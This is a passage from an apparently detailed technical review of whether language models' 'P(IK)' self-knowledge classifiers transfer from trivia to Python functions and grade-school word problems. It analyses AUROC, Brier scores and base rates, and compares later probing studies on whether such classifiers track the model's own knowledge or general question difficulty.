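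Arithmetic counts against this third explanation, because it also requires working something out, yet the trivia-only classifier ranked arithmetic problems very well. The explanation could still hold if that ranking came mostly from visible cues such as the length of the numbers, since a LAMBADA passage has no equally obvious sign of difficulty.

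## From trivia to writing Python functions

The trivia-only classifier ranked Python problems better than LAMBADA problems but far worse than arithmetic problems. Its Brier score was still better on Python than on arithmetic, probably because the model could write only a minority of the functions, and low predicted probabilities incur little penalty when most attempts fail.

### Eight thousand functions from GitHub

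Kadavath and colleagues collected Python projects from GitHub that had at least one file with "test" in its name. They ran each project's tests with a tool that records which lines the tests execute, and kept every non-test function with at least half of its lines covered by passing tests. They split the resulting 8,000 functions into 6,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

Each prompt ends with a function's docstring, the short description that programmers write under its name. With an invented file, the last lines look like this:

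```python
import re
from datetime import date

def first_date(text):
    """Return the first date in text, or None if there isn't one."""
```

A "known" function is one that passes its project's tests in more than half of the model's attempts.

Tests are an imperfect measure of correctness. If they cover only half of a function's lines, the model's version may pass despite a mistake in code they never run. They may also require something the docstring leaves open. In the example, "03/04/2021" could be a day in March or in April, and a test would probably accept only one. The labels therefore depend partly on information that isn't in the prompt, so even an ideal classifier would make some errors.

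Kadavath and colleagues also name HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 hand-written Python problems, as a test of transfer, but their table of transfer results has no row for it. They added the GitHub functions because HumanEval is not very large, which is a reasonable concern. If a model could solve a fifth of the problems, an AUROC of 0.69 would have a standard error of about 0.055 on 164 problems, compared with 0.016 on 2,000. The 95% range on HumanEval would run from about 0.58 to 0.80, which is too wide to distinguish a weak classifier from a fairly good one.

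### How a docstring differs from a trivia question

The trivia-only classifier learned to give its score right after "Answer:". A Python prompt has no solved examples and no question, and it ends with the closing quotation marks of a docstring. Much of the prompt may be code for other parts of the project.

The answers also differ, since a trivia question usually has one correct answer of a few words, while most functions can be written correctly in many ways. Kadavath and colleagues also tried predicting success from the entropy of a model's sampled answers, a measure of how varied they are, on the theory that a model gives varied answers when it doesn't know the right one. On HumanEval, entropy became a worse predictor as models grew, because the larger models often wrote several different correct solutions. If the trivia-only classifier had learned to give low scores whenever the model's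 answers would vary, it would also have given low scores to problems the model could solve in several ways. This is a hypothesis that the 2022 experiments don't test.

Some of the functions may be closer to trivia than they look, because the model may have already seen them in its pretraining data, about 10% of which was code. Reproducing a familiar function relies partly on recall, as answering trivia does.

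### About half of the achievable ranking

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia-only | Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Trivia-only | Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 |
| Four-task | Python functions | 0.881 | 0.109 |

The trivia-only classifier scored the known function higher in about 69% of random pairs of one known and one unknown function. Guessing would get 50%, and the four-task classifier got about 88%. Training on trivia alone therefore gave about half the improvement over guessing that training on all four tasks gave. That share was 88% for arithmetic and 30% for LAMBADA.

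Suppose the model can write 20 of 100 functions and a programmer keeps only the 20 with the highest scores. Choosing 20 at random would give about four that the model can write. If the scores for known and unknown functions follow bell curves of equal width, the trivia-only classifier would give seven or eight, and the four-task classifier about 13. The trivia-only scores would help, but most of the functions kept would still be ones the model usually gets wrong.

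The unfamiliar layout may explain part of the gap between the two classifiers, but a familiar layout doesn't guarantee a good ranking. LAMBADA prompts share the trivia layout, yet the trivia-only classifier ranked them even less accurately than the Python functions. To measure the effect of layout, one could put ten solved functions before each new one, with "Question" and "Answer" labels, and check how much the AUROC improves.

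### Why the Brier score looks better than on arithmetic

The trivia-only classifier had a better Brier score on Python (0.164) than on arithmetic (0.194), but a worse AUROC (0.687 on Python and 0.928 on arithmetic). A difference in base rates can explain this.

A classifier that always predicts the base rate q has a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.16 if the model knows 20% of the functions. It can't distinguish between any two functions, but its score would be slightly better than the trivia-only classifier's 0.164.

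Underconfidence also raises the Brier score less when the base rate is low. If the model knows a fraction q of the problems, giving every problem the same score s adds (q − s)² to the Brier score. A constant score of 0.05 therefore adds about 0.02 when the model knows 20% of the problems and about 0.20 when it knows half. The trivia-only classifier could be underconfident on both tasks and still have a much smaller Brier penalty for it on Python.

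Kadavath and colleagues point out the same effect in a related experiment where models judged answers they had already written. On HumanEval, the smaller models' solutions were almost always wrong, so a model could get a very low Brier score by giving every solution a near-zero probability of being correct.

There is a more recent example in the results of Yang and colleagues. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that the open model Olmo-3-7B nearly always gets wrong, the percentages it stated had a Brier score of 0.274. Isotonic regression cut this to 0.014, almost the same as the 0.013 of a trained probe. On the easier TriviaQA, the same adjustment only reduced the score from 0.272 to 0.184, and the probe scored 0.110. (These scores compare predictions with the fraction of correct samples, so they aren't comparable with the 2022 figures.)

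#### Estimating the base rate

The text and tables of the 2022 paper don't give the base rate for the Python functions, but the published scores narrow it down. The four-task classifier was trained on Python, so it should do at least as well as a constant prediction. If it does, its Brier score of 0.109 implies a base rate between 12% and 88%.

A narrower estimate needs stronger assumptions. If the four-task classifier is well calibrated and its scores, before conversion to probabilities, follow bell curves of equal width for known and unknown functions, then its AUROC of 0.881 and Brier score of 0.109 are both possible only if the base rate is about 24% or about 76%. The lower figure is more plausible because Kadavath and colleagues describe the trivia-only classifier's scores on new tasks as mostly too low. If the model knew 76% of the functions, low scores would have made that classifier's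 Brier score much worse than 0.164, as they did on LAMBADA.

The same method gives a base rate of roughly 40% to 60% for arithmetic. One can then estimate what the trivia-only classifier would have scored with the same ranking but perfect calibration:

| | Arithmetic | Python functions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated base rate | 40–60% | 24% |
| Brier score for always predicting the base rate | 0.24–0.25 | 0.18 |
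| Brier score with the same AUROC and perfect calibration | about 0.11 | about 0.165 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.194 | 0.164 |

Poor calibration accounts for almost half of the Brier score on arithmetic but almost none of it on Python, so even perfect recalibration would barely change the Python score. A user with graded arithmetic problems could remove much of the error by adjusting the classifier's probabilities, but a user with graded Python functions would do better to train a new classifier on them.

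These estimates are rough. If the four-task classifier is somewhat miscalibrated, the true base rate for Python is below 24%. At a base rate of 20%, perfect calibration would improve the trivia-only classifier's score by about 0.016, and always predicting 20% would score better than that classifier does. In either case, the Python score looks good mainly because the task has a low base rate.

### No later test on code

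No one appears to have replicated the 2022 Python result. The closest later study, by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, included no programming tasks. They also note that the 2022 team released no code that others could use to repeat or adapt the method. None of the seven datasets used by Yang and colleagues involves programming.

Other studies of transfer from question answering also leave out code. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a classifier to predict from a query alone whether Llama2-7B would give an unfaithful answer. After training on question answering, it was right 73% of the time on unseen question-answering tasks and 65% on translation. A classifier trained on translation was right only 37.5% of the time on question answering. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, moved probes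 between trivia, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice, and found that performance dropped most when the type of task changed.

Research on code has mostly trained and tested classifiers on code. It shows that a model's activations contain useful information about whether its code will be correct before it starts writing. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, reached an AUROC of 0.881 with a probe trained on coding problems, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on coding problems, but say they did not test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to code. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, describes the evidence on how such methods generalise in code generation as limited, and tests transfer only between coding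 tasks.

Even that kind of transfer is uneven. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested how well predictors transfer between LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that use existing software libraries. The predictors read the finished program, so they had more information than a P(IK) classifier. They could still predict correctness on the other benchmark, but largely by recognising problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much less able to tell good from bad solutions to the same problem. This is mildly encouraging for P(IK), which gives one score per problem and so only needs to recognise hard problems, but it doesn't show that a classifier could learn to recognise hard programming problems from trivia.

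*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from code to ordinary language. It applied a probe trained only on code to 1,200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of true and hallucinated answers from several fields. The probe detected some of the hallucinations but was much less well calibrated than on code. This suggests that signs of error in the two domains overlap somewhat. However, the probe scored existing answers and did not predict success in advance.

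A replication would be practical with current open models. Qwen3-4B, the model Di Cicco used, solved 40% of 444 LiveCodeBench problems on the first attempt, which leaves plenty of both solved and unsolved problems. Reporting the base rate alongside the Brier score would show whether the classifier did better than a constant prediction.

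## From trivia to mathematical word problems

The trivia-only classifier ranked the grade-school word problems in GSM8K about as poorly as it ranked the items in LAMBADA. The four-task classifier, which hadn't trained on word problems either, ranked them better, but its scores were too high. The trivia-only classifier's scores were mostly too low.

GSM8K contains 8,500 problems, each needing two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution takes three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, so a classifier can't rely on a few problem types as it could in the arithmetic set. They thought a bright middle-school student should solve every problem, but the language models of the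 time could not.

### A harder task and a lower cut-off

Kadavath and colleagues tested only their largest model on GSM8K because its problems are difficult. As with trivia, the model wrote 30 answers to each problem, but each answer included written reasoning, and they graded only the final number.

Few problems had a ground-truth P(IK) above 0.5. For some charts, Kadavath and colleagues therefore moved the cut-off for a known problem to 0.25, which 8 correct answers out of 30 are enough to pass, instead of 16. This gives the charts more known problems to show, but "known" then includes problems that the model usually gets wrong. The scores below use the standard cut-off of 0.5:

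| Classifier | Tested on | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia-only | Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 |
| Trivia-only | GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 |
| Four-task | GSM8K | 0.752 | 0.121 |

Training on three more tasks doubled the improvement in AUROC over guessing. Neither classifier was trained on GSM8K, so these results don't show how far above 0.752 the same method could score with that training.

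This is the only test of how the four-task classifier transfers, and it doesn't show which of the added tasks helped. Arithmetic is an obvious candidate, since word problems contain sums, but training on LAMBADA may have taught the classifier to handle longer texts. Variety alone might have helped by making the classifier rely less on features specific to trivia. Training more classifiers, each with one task left out, would distinguish between these explanations.

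### What the Brier scores hide

Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K Brier scores are somewhat misleading because they mostly reflect problems that the model gets wrong and that receive low scores. A classifier that gave every problem a score of 0 would have a Brier score equal to the fraction of problems the model knows. It would beat the trivia-only classifier if that fraction were below 20%, and the four-task classifier if it were below 12%.

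The paper's text and tables don't give the base rate, but we can roughly estimate it from the published scores. If the trivia-only scores were too low at every level, the base rate must be at least 20%, because scores that are too low can't do worse than scores of 0. If the four-task scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the Python estimate, the base rate is at most about 17%. These ranges don't quite overlap, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but a base rate between 17% and 20% fits both assumptions best. Always predicting that base rate would give a Brier score of 0.14 to 0.16, better than the trivia-only classifier's 0.200 but worse than the four-task classifier's 0.121.

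The warning applies mainly to comparisons between tasks. The four-task classifier had a much lower AUROC on GSM8K than on trivia, even though its score of 0.121 on GSM8K was better than its 0.145 on trivia. The two classifiers were tested on the same word problems with the same labels, so the drop from 0.200 to 0.121 is a real improvement.

### From scores that are too low to scores that are too high

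Kadavath and colleagues also plotted the calibration of both classifiers on GSM8K. The trivia-only classifier was mostly underconfident. The classifier trained on four tasks was better calibrated but overconfident.

The trivia-only classifier's scores were too low on arithmetic and LAMBADA, but raising the four-task classifier's scores on GSM8K would have made them worse. A user therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower scores on a new task without graded problems from it.

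The chart's appearance also depends on the cut-off, which the caption doesn't give. If the model solves a problem 35% of the time, a classifier that scores it 0.35 is correct. But with 30 samples, the problem counts as known about 88% of the time at a cut-off of 0.25 and only 3% of the time at 0.5, so the same correct score would look far too low at the first cut-off and far too high at the second. The contrast between the two classifiers should hold at either cut-off because they share a chart, but the extent of the four-task classifier's overconfidence is less certain.

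A much more capable model was also overconfident on much harder mathematics, though its stated probabilities still ranked problems usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis and state its chance of resolving each one. On the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, the average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine (10.3%). The AUROC was 0.714, but the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5.

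Part of this overconfidence may arise because the model kept only conjectures to which it gave at least a 50% chance, which favours those whose chances it overestimated. The AUROC is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.10, because there were only nine successes.

### Predicting steps that the model hasn't written

On GSM8K, the classifier gives its score before the model has written the steps its answer depends on. Cobbe and colleagues note that a single mistake often ruins a solution, because the models they studied could not correct their own errors.

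Small errors in estimating the chance of success at each step therefore compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it solves 90% of two-step problems and 66% of eight-step problems. At 90% per step, it solves 81% and 43%. A classifier that misjudges each step by 5 percentage points is then off by 9 points on two-step problems and 23 points on eight-step problems, which is enough to move an eight-step problem across the 0.5 cut-off.

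This could also explain the four-task classifier's overconfidence. The sums in the cookie problem are easy, and the classifier may have learned from arithmetic to score easy sums highly without accounting for the number of steps or the chance of misreading the story. Comparing its errors on two-step and eight-step problems would test this.

The trivia-only classifier has a different difficulty, because trivia answers don't include working. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the final answer directly. If the trivia-only classifier had learned to detect whether the model could answer at once, its scores would be too low because they wouldn't account for the benefit of writing out the steps. The 2022 experiments don't test this explanation either.

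Not knowing the steps doesn't make a good forecast impossible. Finlay and colleagues distinguish the chance of success given only the question from the chance given the question, the reasoning and the answer. P(IK) is the first of these, and it averages over every solution the model might write:

P(correct | question) = Σ P(solution | question) × P(correct | question, solution)

A classifier can get this average right without knowing which of the 30 attempts will fail.

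Still, there is evidence that a finished solution is a better guide to success in mathematics than the question alone. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models to estimate their chance of success before and after answering. On mathematics, the average AUROC for two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 afterwards. Gains on factual questions were smaller. The models answered at temperature 0, which largely removes randomness from their answers, so sampling luck can't explain much of the gain. The five open models improved less on mathematics, from 0.59 to 0.62.

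*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern within the reasoning itself. Its probe was at best 79% accurate at predicting whether the next intermediate answer would be correct, and 14 percentage points less accurate when used a tenth of the way towards that answer.

However, later steps of a solution don't always improve predictions of success. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on activations from two open models to predict success on three sets of mathematics problems. Before the model started writing, the networks' accuracy was between 60% and 76.4%, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on olympiad problems, it was 76.4% before the solution and 75.9% after it. A classifier given only the problem's text reached 69.1%, so the wording alone accounted for much of the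 early accuracy. All these classifiers were trained on mathematics, so the results show that useful information exists before the solution, but not that a trivia-trained classifier would detect it.

Longer reasoning can make it harder to predict whether a model will answer correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on mathematics and varied how much reasoning gpt-oss-20b did. Moving from low to high effort raised the model's accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so at least some of the information remained in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

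GSM8K has become too easy for repeating the 2022 test well on current models. The models that Lugoloobi and colleagues compared on it solved 85% to 95% of the problems, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes it as a saturated benchmark whose remaining errors people attribute to faulty labels. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. Even so, if a model fails only 5% of the problems, faulty ones could make up as much as two fifths of its failures. A classifier would then score lower for failing to predict mistakes in the dataset.

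### Adding hints to the problem

In a separate experiment, Kadavath and colleagues added hints to the problems and checked whether P(IK) changed. A full hint is a worked solution, including the final number. In their example, a school class needs 400 points to go on a trip, and the hint shows how to calculate each pupil's points, add them to get 255, and subtract that from 400 to find that the class is 145 short.

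They varied the hints in two ways:

| Hint | How they made it | Effect on P(IK) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial or complete | Cut the worked solution at fixed fractions of its length | Generally higher as the hint gets longer |
| Wrong | Took a solution by the 52-billion-parameter model that reached a wrong answer | Lower than with a correct hint, but the classifier was "partially fooled" |
| Irrelevant | Took a hint written for another problem | Lower than with no hint |

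The experiment tested both classifiers with the partial and complete hints. The four-task classifier's scores rose more consistently, especially with partial hints. Only the four-task classifier was tested with the wrong and irrelevant hints, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trivia-only classifier could distinguish those from correct ones.

The irrelevant hints are the control that the experiment with Wikipedia articles lacked, and they show that extra text or calculation alone doesn't raise the score. But they contain the wrong names and numbers, so a classifier could distinguish them from relevant hints without following any of the reasoning. In the school example, it could detect that a hint never mentions Adam or Betty.

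Wrong hints are a harder test because they are about the right problem. The lower scores suggest that the four-task classifier responded to more than shared names and numbers. But it may have responded partly to style, because the correct hints appear to be GSM8K's own human-written solutions, while the model wrote the wrong ones. The wrong hints may also have come more often from hard problems, on which the model makes more mistakes. Giving the same problem two hints by the same model, one correct and one wrong, would rule out both explanations.

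The wrong hints partly worked, which isn't surprising because the model had produced these mistakes itself. Kadavath and colleagues found elsewhere that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible. The classifier is a fine-tuned version of the same model, so it may fail to detect the same errors.

Ideally, a wrong hint should lower P(IK) whenever it makes the model less likely to succeed. Later studies suggest that wrong hints often do hurt performance. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models' accuracy dropped when they received incorrect hints in the form of complex equations, and *Give me a hint* (2024) found that random and adversarial hints reduced performance on mathematics problems. The lower P(IK) scores for irrelevant hints therefore moved in a sensible direction. But if a wrong hint misleads the classifier, P(IK) may rise while the model becomes less reliable.

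Like the article experiment, the hint experiment tests only whether P(IK) moves in the right direction, because the paper gives no success rates for the problems with hints. For example, a complete hint might raise P(IK) from 0.2 to 0.6 but raise the model's success rate from 0.3 to 0.95, because the model can copy the answer. P(IK) would have correctly risen, but the classifier would be more underconfident than before. Sampling another 30 answers with each hint would show whether P(IK) rose by the right amount.

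## Does the classifier track the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty?

A P(IK) classifier can do well on trivia without detecting anything about its own model. Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a classifier that recognises them will usually be right. Kadavath and colleagues ran two experiments to check for this problem. The classifiers did pick up some information specific to their own model, but the effect was small and was tested only on trivia. Later studies of open models found a similarly small effect on factual questions and none on mathematics.

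A classifier trained on trivia might transfer to judging Python functions if it detects whether the model has found an answer, but not if it has only learned which trivia subjects are hard.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The classifier may have learned a general form of self-assessment. On this explanation, some internal state accompanies success on any task, and the classifier detects it. Its ranking should then survive on new tasks, but its probabilities should fail because they depend on the base rate for trivia. If the internal state is equally informative on both tasks, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

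correct odds = trivia odds × [q_new/(1 − q_new)] ÷ [q_trivia/(1 − q_trivia)]

Here q is the base rate, and the odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p). If the model knows half of the trivia questions, a score of 0.4 should become 0.67 on a task where it knows 75% of the questions, and 0.14 on one where it knows 20%. Without the correction, scores are too low on the easier task and too high on the harder one, but their order is right on both.

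Alternatively, the classifier may have learned cues about which trivia is obscure, such as rare names or subjects the model often gets wrong. These cues are of little use in a story passage or a word problem, so the classifier should rank those questions poorly as well as give them inaccurate probabilities.

It is also possible that models have separate internal signals for recalling facts and for reasoning. A classifier trained on trivia would then rely on the recall signal, so it should transfer to other factual questions but not to tasks that depend on reasoning.

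The 2022 transfer results don't settle whether the classifier tracks knowledge or difficulty. The strong ranking on arithmetic favours self-assessment, while the weak rankings on LAMBADA and GSM8K count against it. A simple change of base rate doesn't explain the direction of the errors on GSM8K. The method used earlier to estimate the Python base rate suggests that the model knew about half of the trivia questions, and it knew far fewer of the word problems. That difference should have made the trivia-only classifier overconfident on GSM8K, but it was mostly underconfident. Half of the separate-signals prediction went untested, because none of the new tasks tested factual recall.

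### Two models with different training data

To separate self-knowledge from general difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict P(IK) using its own TriviaQA results.

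The two models got many of the same questions right and wrong, so the test used only questions where they differed. There were 650 that only A got right and 826 that only B got right. The average scores were:

| Set of questions | Score from A's classifier | Score from B's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only A was right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B was right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each classifier gave higher scores to the set of questions its own model could answer. If both measured only general difficulty, they would have agreed on which set was harder, so the scores contain some information specific to each model.

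The differences are only about 0.06, and all four averages are below one half. Chance may have reduced the differences, because a model answers some questions correctly only part of the time, and some of those questions probably ended up in their set by chance.

The result also doesn't show that the classifiers detected anything inside their models. If the web text taught one model a lot about television, that model would answer more television questions correctly, and its classifier could learn from the training labels to give those questions high scores. Anyone with the same record of right and wrong answers could learn the same rule without access to the model.

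### Swapping the starting model

The second experiment addresses this objection. Kadavath and colleagues trained each of two pretrained models, A and B, to predict either its own results or the other's, producing four classifiers. If access to a model's own internal state helps, a classifier that starts from A should predict A's results better than one that starts from B does, and the reverse should hold for B's results.

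| Starting model | Predicting A: AUROC | Brier score | Predicting B: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.1491 | 0.8460 | 0.1582 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.1497 | 0.8717 | 0.1443 |

The starting model made no real difference when the classifier predicted whether model A knew the answer, but starting from B rather than from A improved the AUROC by 0.026 when it predicted whether B knew. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging" and found much the same when they looked only at questions where the models differed.

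The results are mixed because B might simply be a better starting point, whichever model it has to predict. Suppose that starting from B adds g to the AUROC, and that starting from the model being predicted adds s. The two comparisons then give

s − g = 0.0002 and s + g = 0.0257

so s and g are both about 0.013. On these assumptions, access to the model itself helps slightly in both cases, but B's general advantage hides the benefit when the task is to predict A. The paper gives no margins of error, however, so an effect this small could be chance.

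A classifier that started from model A and predicted whether model B would answer correctly achieved 93% of the improvement over guessing of one that started from B. Most of the ability to rank trivia questions therefore doesn't depend on information available only inside B.

A and B shared some training data, so they can probably answer many of the same questions. If A's activations show that A can answer a question, B is more likely to be able to answer it too, so the wording of the question doesn't necessarily explain the rest.

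Both experiments used only TriviaQA, so they can't show that self-specific information transfers to other tasks. One test would be to train the same four classifiers on trivia and measure how well they predict success on arithmetic. If they rely on self-assessment, each model's arithmetic results should be easiest to predict with classifiers initialized from that model.

### Swapping models again, with open models

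Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the swap with open models. They trained each model to predict from the question alone whether it or another model would answer correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. For three pairs of models, they report these AUROCs:

| Pair (first / second) | First, predicted by itself | First, predicted by the second | Second, predicted by itself | Second, predicted by the first |
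|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B / Llama3-70B | 0.763 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Qwen2.5-7B / Llama3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B / Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.714 |

In each pair, only one model predicts its own correctness better than the other model predicts it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. The calculation used for A and B gives an average self-advantage of 0.005 to 0.013, so the 2022 figure is at the top of this range. But Qwen2.5-7B's two AUROCs for predicting its own correctness differ by 0.011, so effects of this size could easily be noise.

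*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons can hide real self-knowledge because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. When its three main models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were compared in pairs, both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that reads one model's activations can therefore predict another model's success fairly well.

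Probes were trained on all the questions and then tested only on those where the two models disagreed. On three factual datasets, probes that read the model's own activations did better than probes that read another model's. Their advantage in AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.015 to 0.034, averaged over layers. They had no advantage on mathematics.

The factual advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues think this is consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory as it processes the question. That supports the idea that there are separate signals for recall and reasoning, although they did not test whether a probe trained on one kind of question works on the other.

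The test probably exaggerates how useful the self-specific information is. When two models disagree, any sign that the other model will succeed is misleading, which puts the probe that reads the other model at a disadvantage. Even so, the published figures imply that the self-reading probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA disagreements, so a classifier with no other information would barely beat guessing on these questions.

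### How much do names and subjects explain?

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much a probe can learn from a question's names and nouns. They replaced each question with a sentence such as "This text discusses Lloyd Webber, musical and US", gave the sentence to the model, and trained probes to predict success on the original question. On TriviaQA, these probes kept 75% of the original improvement over guessing. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school word problems, their AUROC was about 0.49, no better than guessing.

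This would be expected if a trivia classifier relied on obscurity cues. It could do well on trivia mostly by recognising names and subjects, but would have little to use on a word problem about savings accounts. However, the model also processes the names, and its activations may show how familiar it is with them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate general obscurity from the model's own knowledge.

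Testing a classifier on questions about new subjects helps to separate the model's knowledge from the question's difficulty. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3-8B's activations to predict whether the model would correctly answer questions from ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70, while that of a small model given only the question's text fell from 0.83 to 0.58.

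Much of what the probe had learned therefore failed to transfer even from one kind of fact to another. But the probe kept more of its performance than the text-only model did, which suggests it had also learned something about Llama's knowledge. If subject cues can transfer this poorly between kinds of factual question, they are unlikely to help much with code or story passages.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success

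A question can be hard for people but easy for a particular model, so comparing the two kinds of difficulty is another way to test what activations contain. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this with problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. Each problem has a difficulty score based on how students performed. They estimated each model's own success rate by sampling 50 answers per problem from the Qwen models and five from gpt-oss-20b.

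They then trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. One set of probes predicted human difficulty and the other predicted the model's success rate. They measured performance by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is perfect and 0 when it is unrelated to the true order. For comparison, they trained predictors on word frequencies alone.

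| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Word frequencies | Own success rate: probe | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

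Human difficulty was much easier to read from the activations than the model's own success rate. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) had found a similar gap across 60 models. Their best probes reached rank correlations of 0.88 for human difficulty on AMC problems and 0.81 on Codeforces programming problems. The best correlation was 0.58 on GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from language models' results.

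Lugoloobi and Russell point out that noisy labels may cause part of the gap. When a model succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate is 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with 50. Noise could therefore explain some of the low correlations for gpt-oss-20b, but much less of the gap for the Qwen models.

With longer reasoning, the probe predicted the model's own success less accurately but still predicted human difficulty well. Some of this decline may come from the labels. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b's majority answer was correct on 84% of the AMC problems, up from 60% at low effort. All five samples were probably correct on many problems, which would leave few differences in success rate for the probe to rank.

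The probes did learn something about the models beyond how difficult the questions are for humans. At every reasoning level, the probe predicted whether gpt-oss-20b's majority answer would be correct better than the human difficulty scores did. As reasoning increased, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the human scores fell from about 0.65 to 0.45.

But predicting a model's success doesn't necessarily require access to that model's activations. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations predicted success on mathematics just as well. Bulut predicted the success of two small open models from just the human difficulty level, the topic and simple features of the text, such as its length. These predictions ranked all of one model's successes above its failures on 16 held-out problems, but the AUROC for the other model was only about 0.7.

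#### Results on code

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the model's five attempts was correct.

| Model | Problems solved | Probe AUROC | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
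| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 77% | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 77% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 79% | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The probes worked best for the weakest models, which probably solved only the simplest problems. Such problems are easy to recognise from their descriptions. Word frequencies alone often predicted success almost as well as the probes did, with an AUROC as high as 0.86 for one of the Qwen coding models. A probe on the model's activations can therefore reach a high AUROC on code largely because of the problem's wording.

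### Which explanation fits best?

The evidence for a general form of self-assessment is weak. Its best support is the 2022 result on arithmetic, where the classifier's ranking of questions carried over but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. A predictor with no special access to the model can produce the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the MMLU results of eight models and used it to predict success on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was nearly the same as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 and 0.895), but its calibration error was much higher (0.105 and 0.023). The predictor also read the answers, which made its task easier than P(IK), but its good ranking didn't depend on self-assessment.

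Separate signals for recall and reasoning fit the results better, although probes can transfer within mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K. In six of seven model settings, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73, compared with 0.63 to 0.77 for probes trained on GSM8K itself. But another model's activations predict success on mathematics equally well, so these probes may detect how hard a problem is for models in general. Only the small signal for factual recall has good evidence of being specific to one model.

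A classifier trained on trivia could learn to detect both whether the model recalls the answer and whether the question looks obscure, and neither would help much on LAMBADA or GSM8K. This explanation doesn't fit arithmetic, unless the classifier treated long numbers like obscure names.

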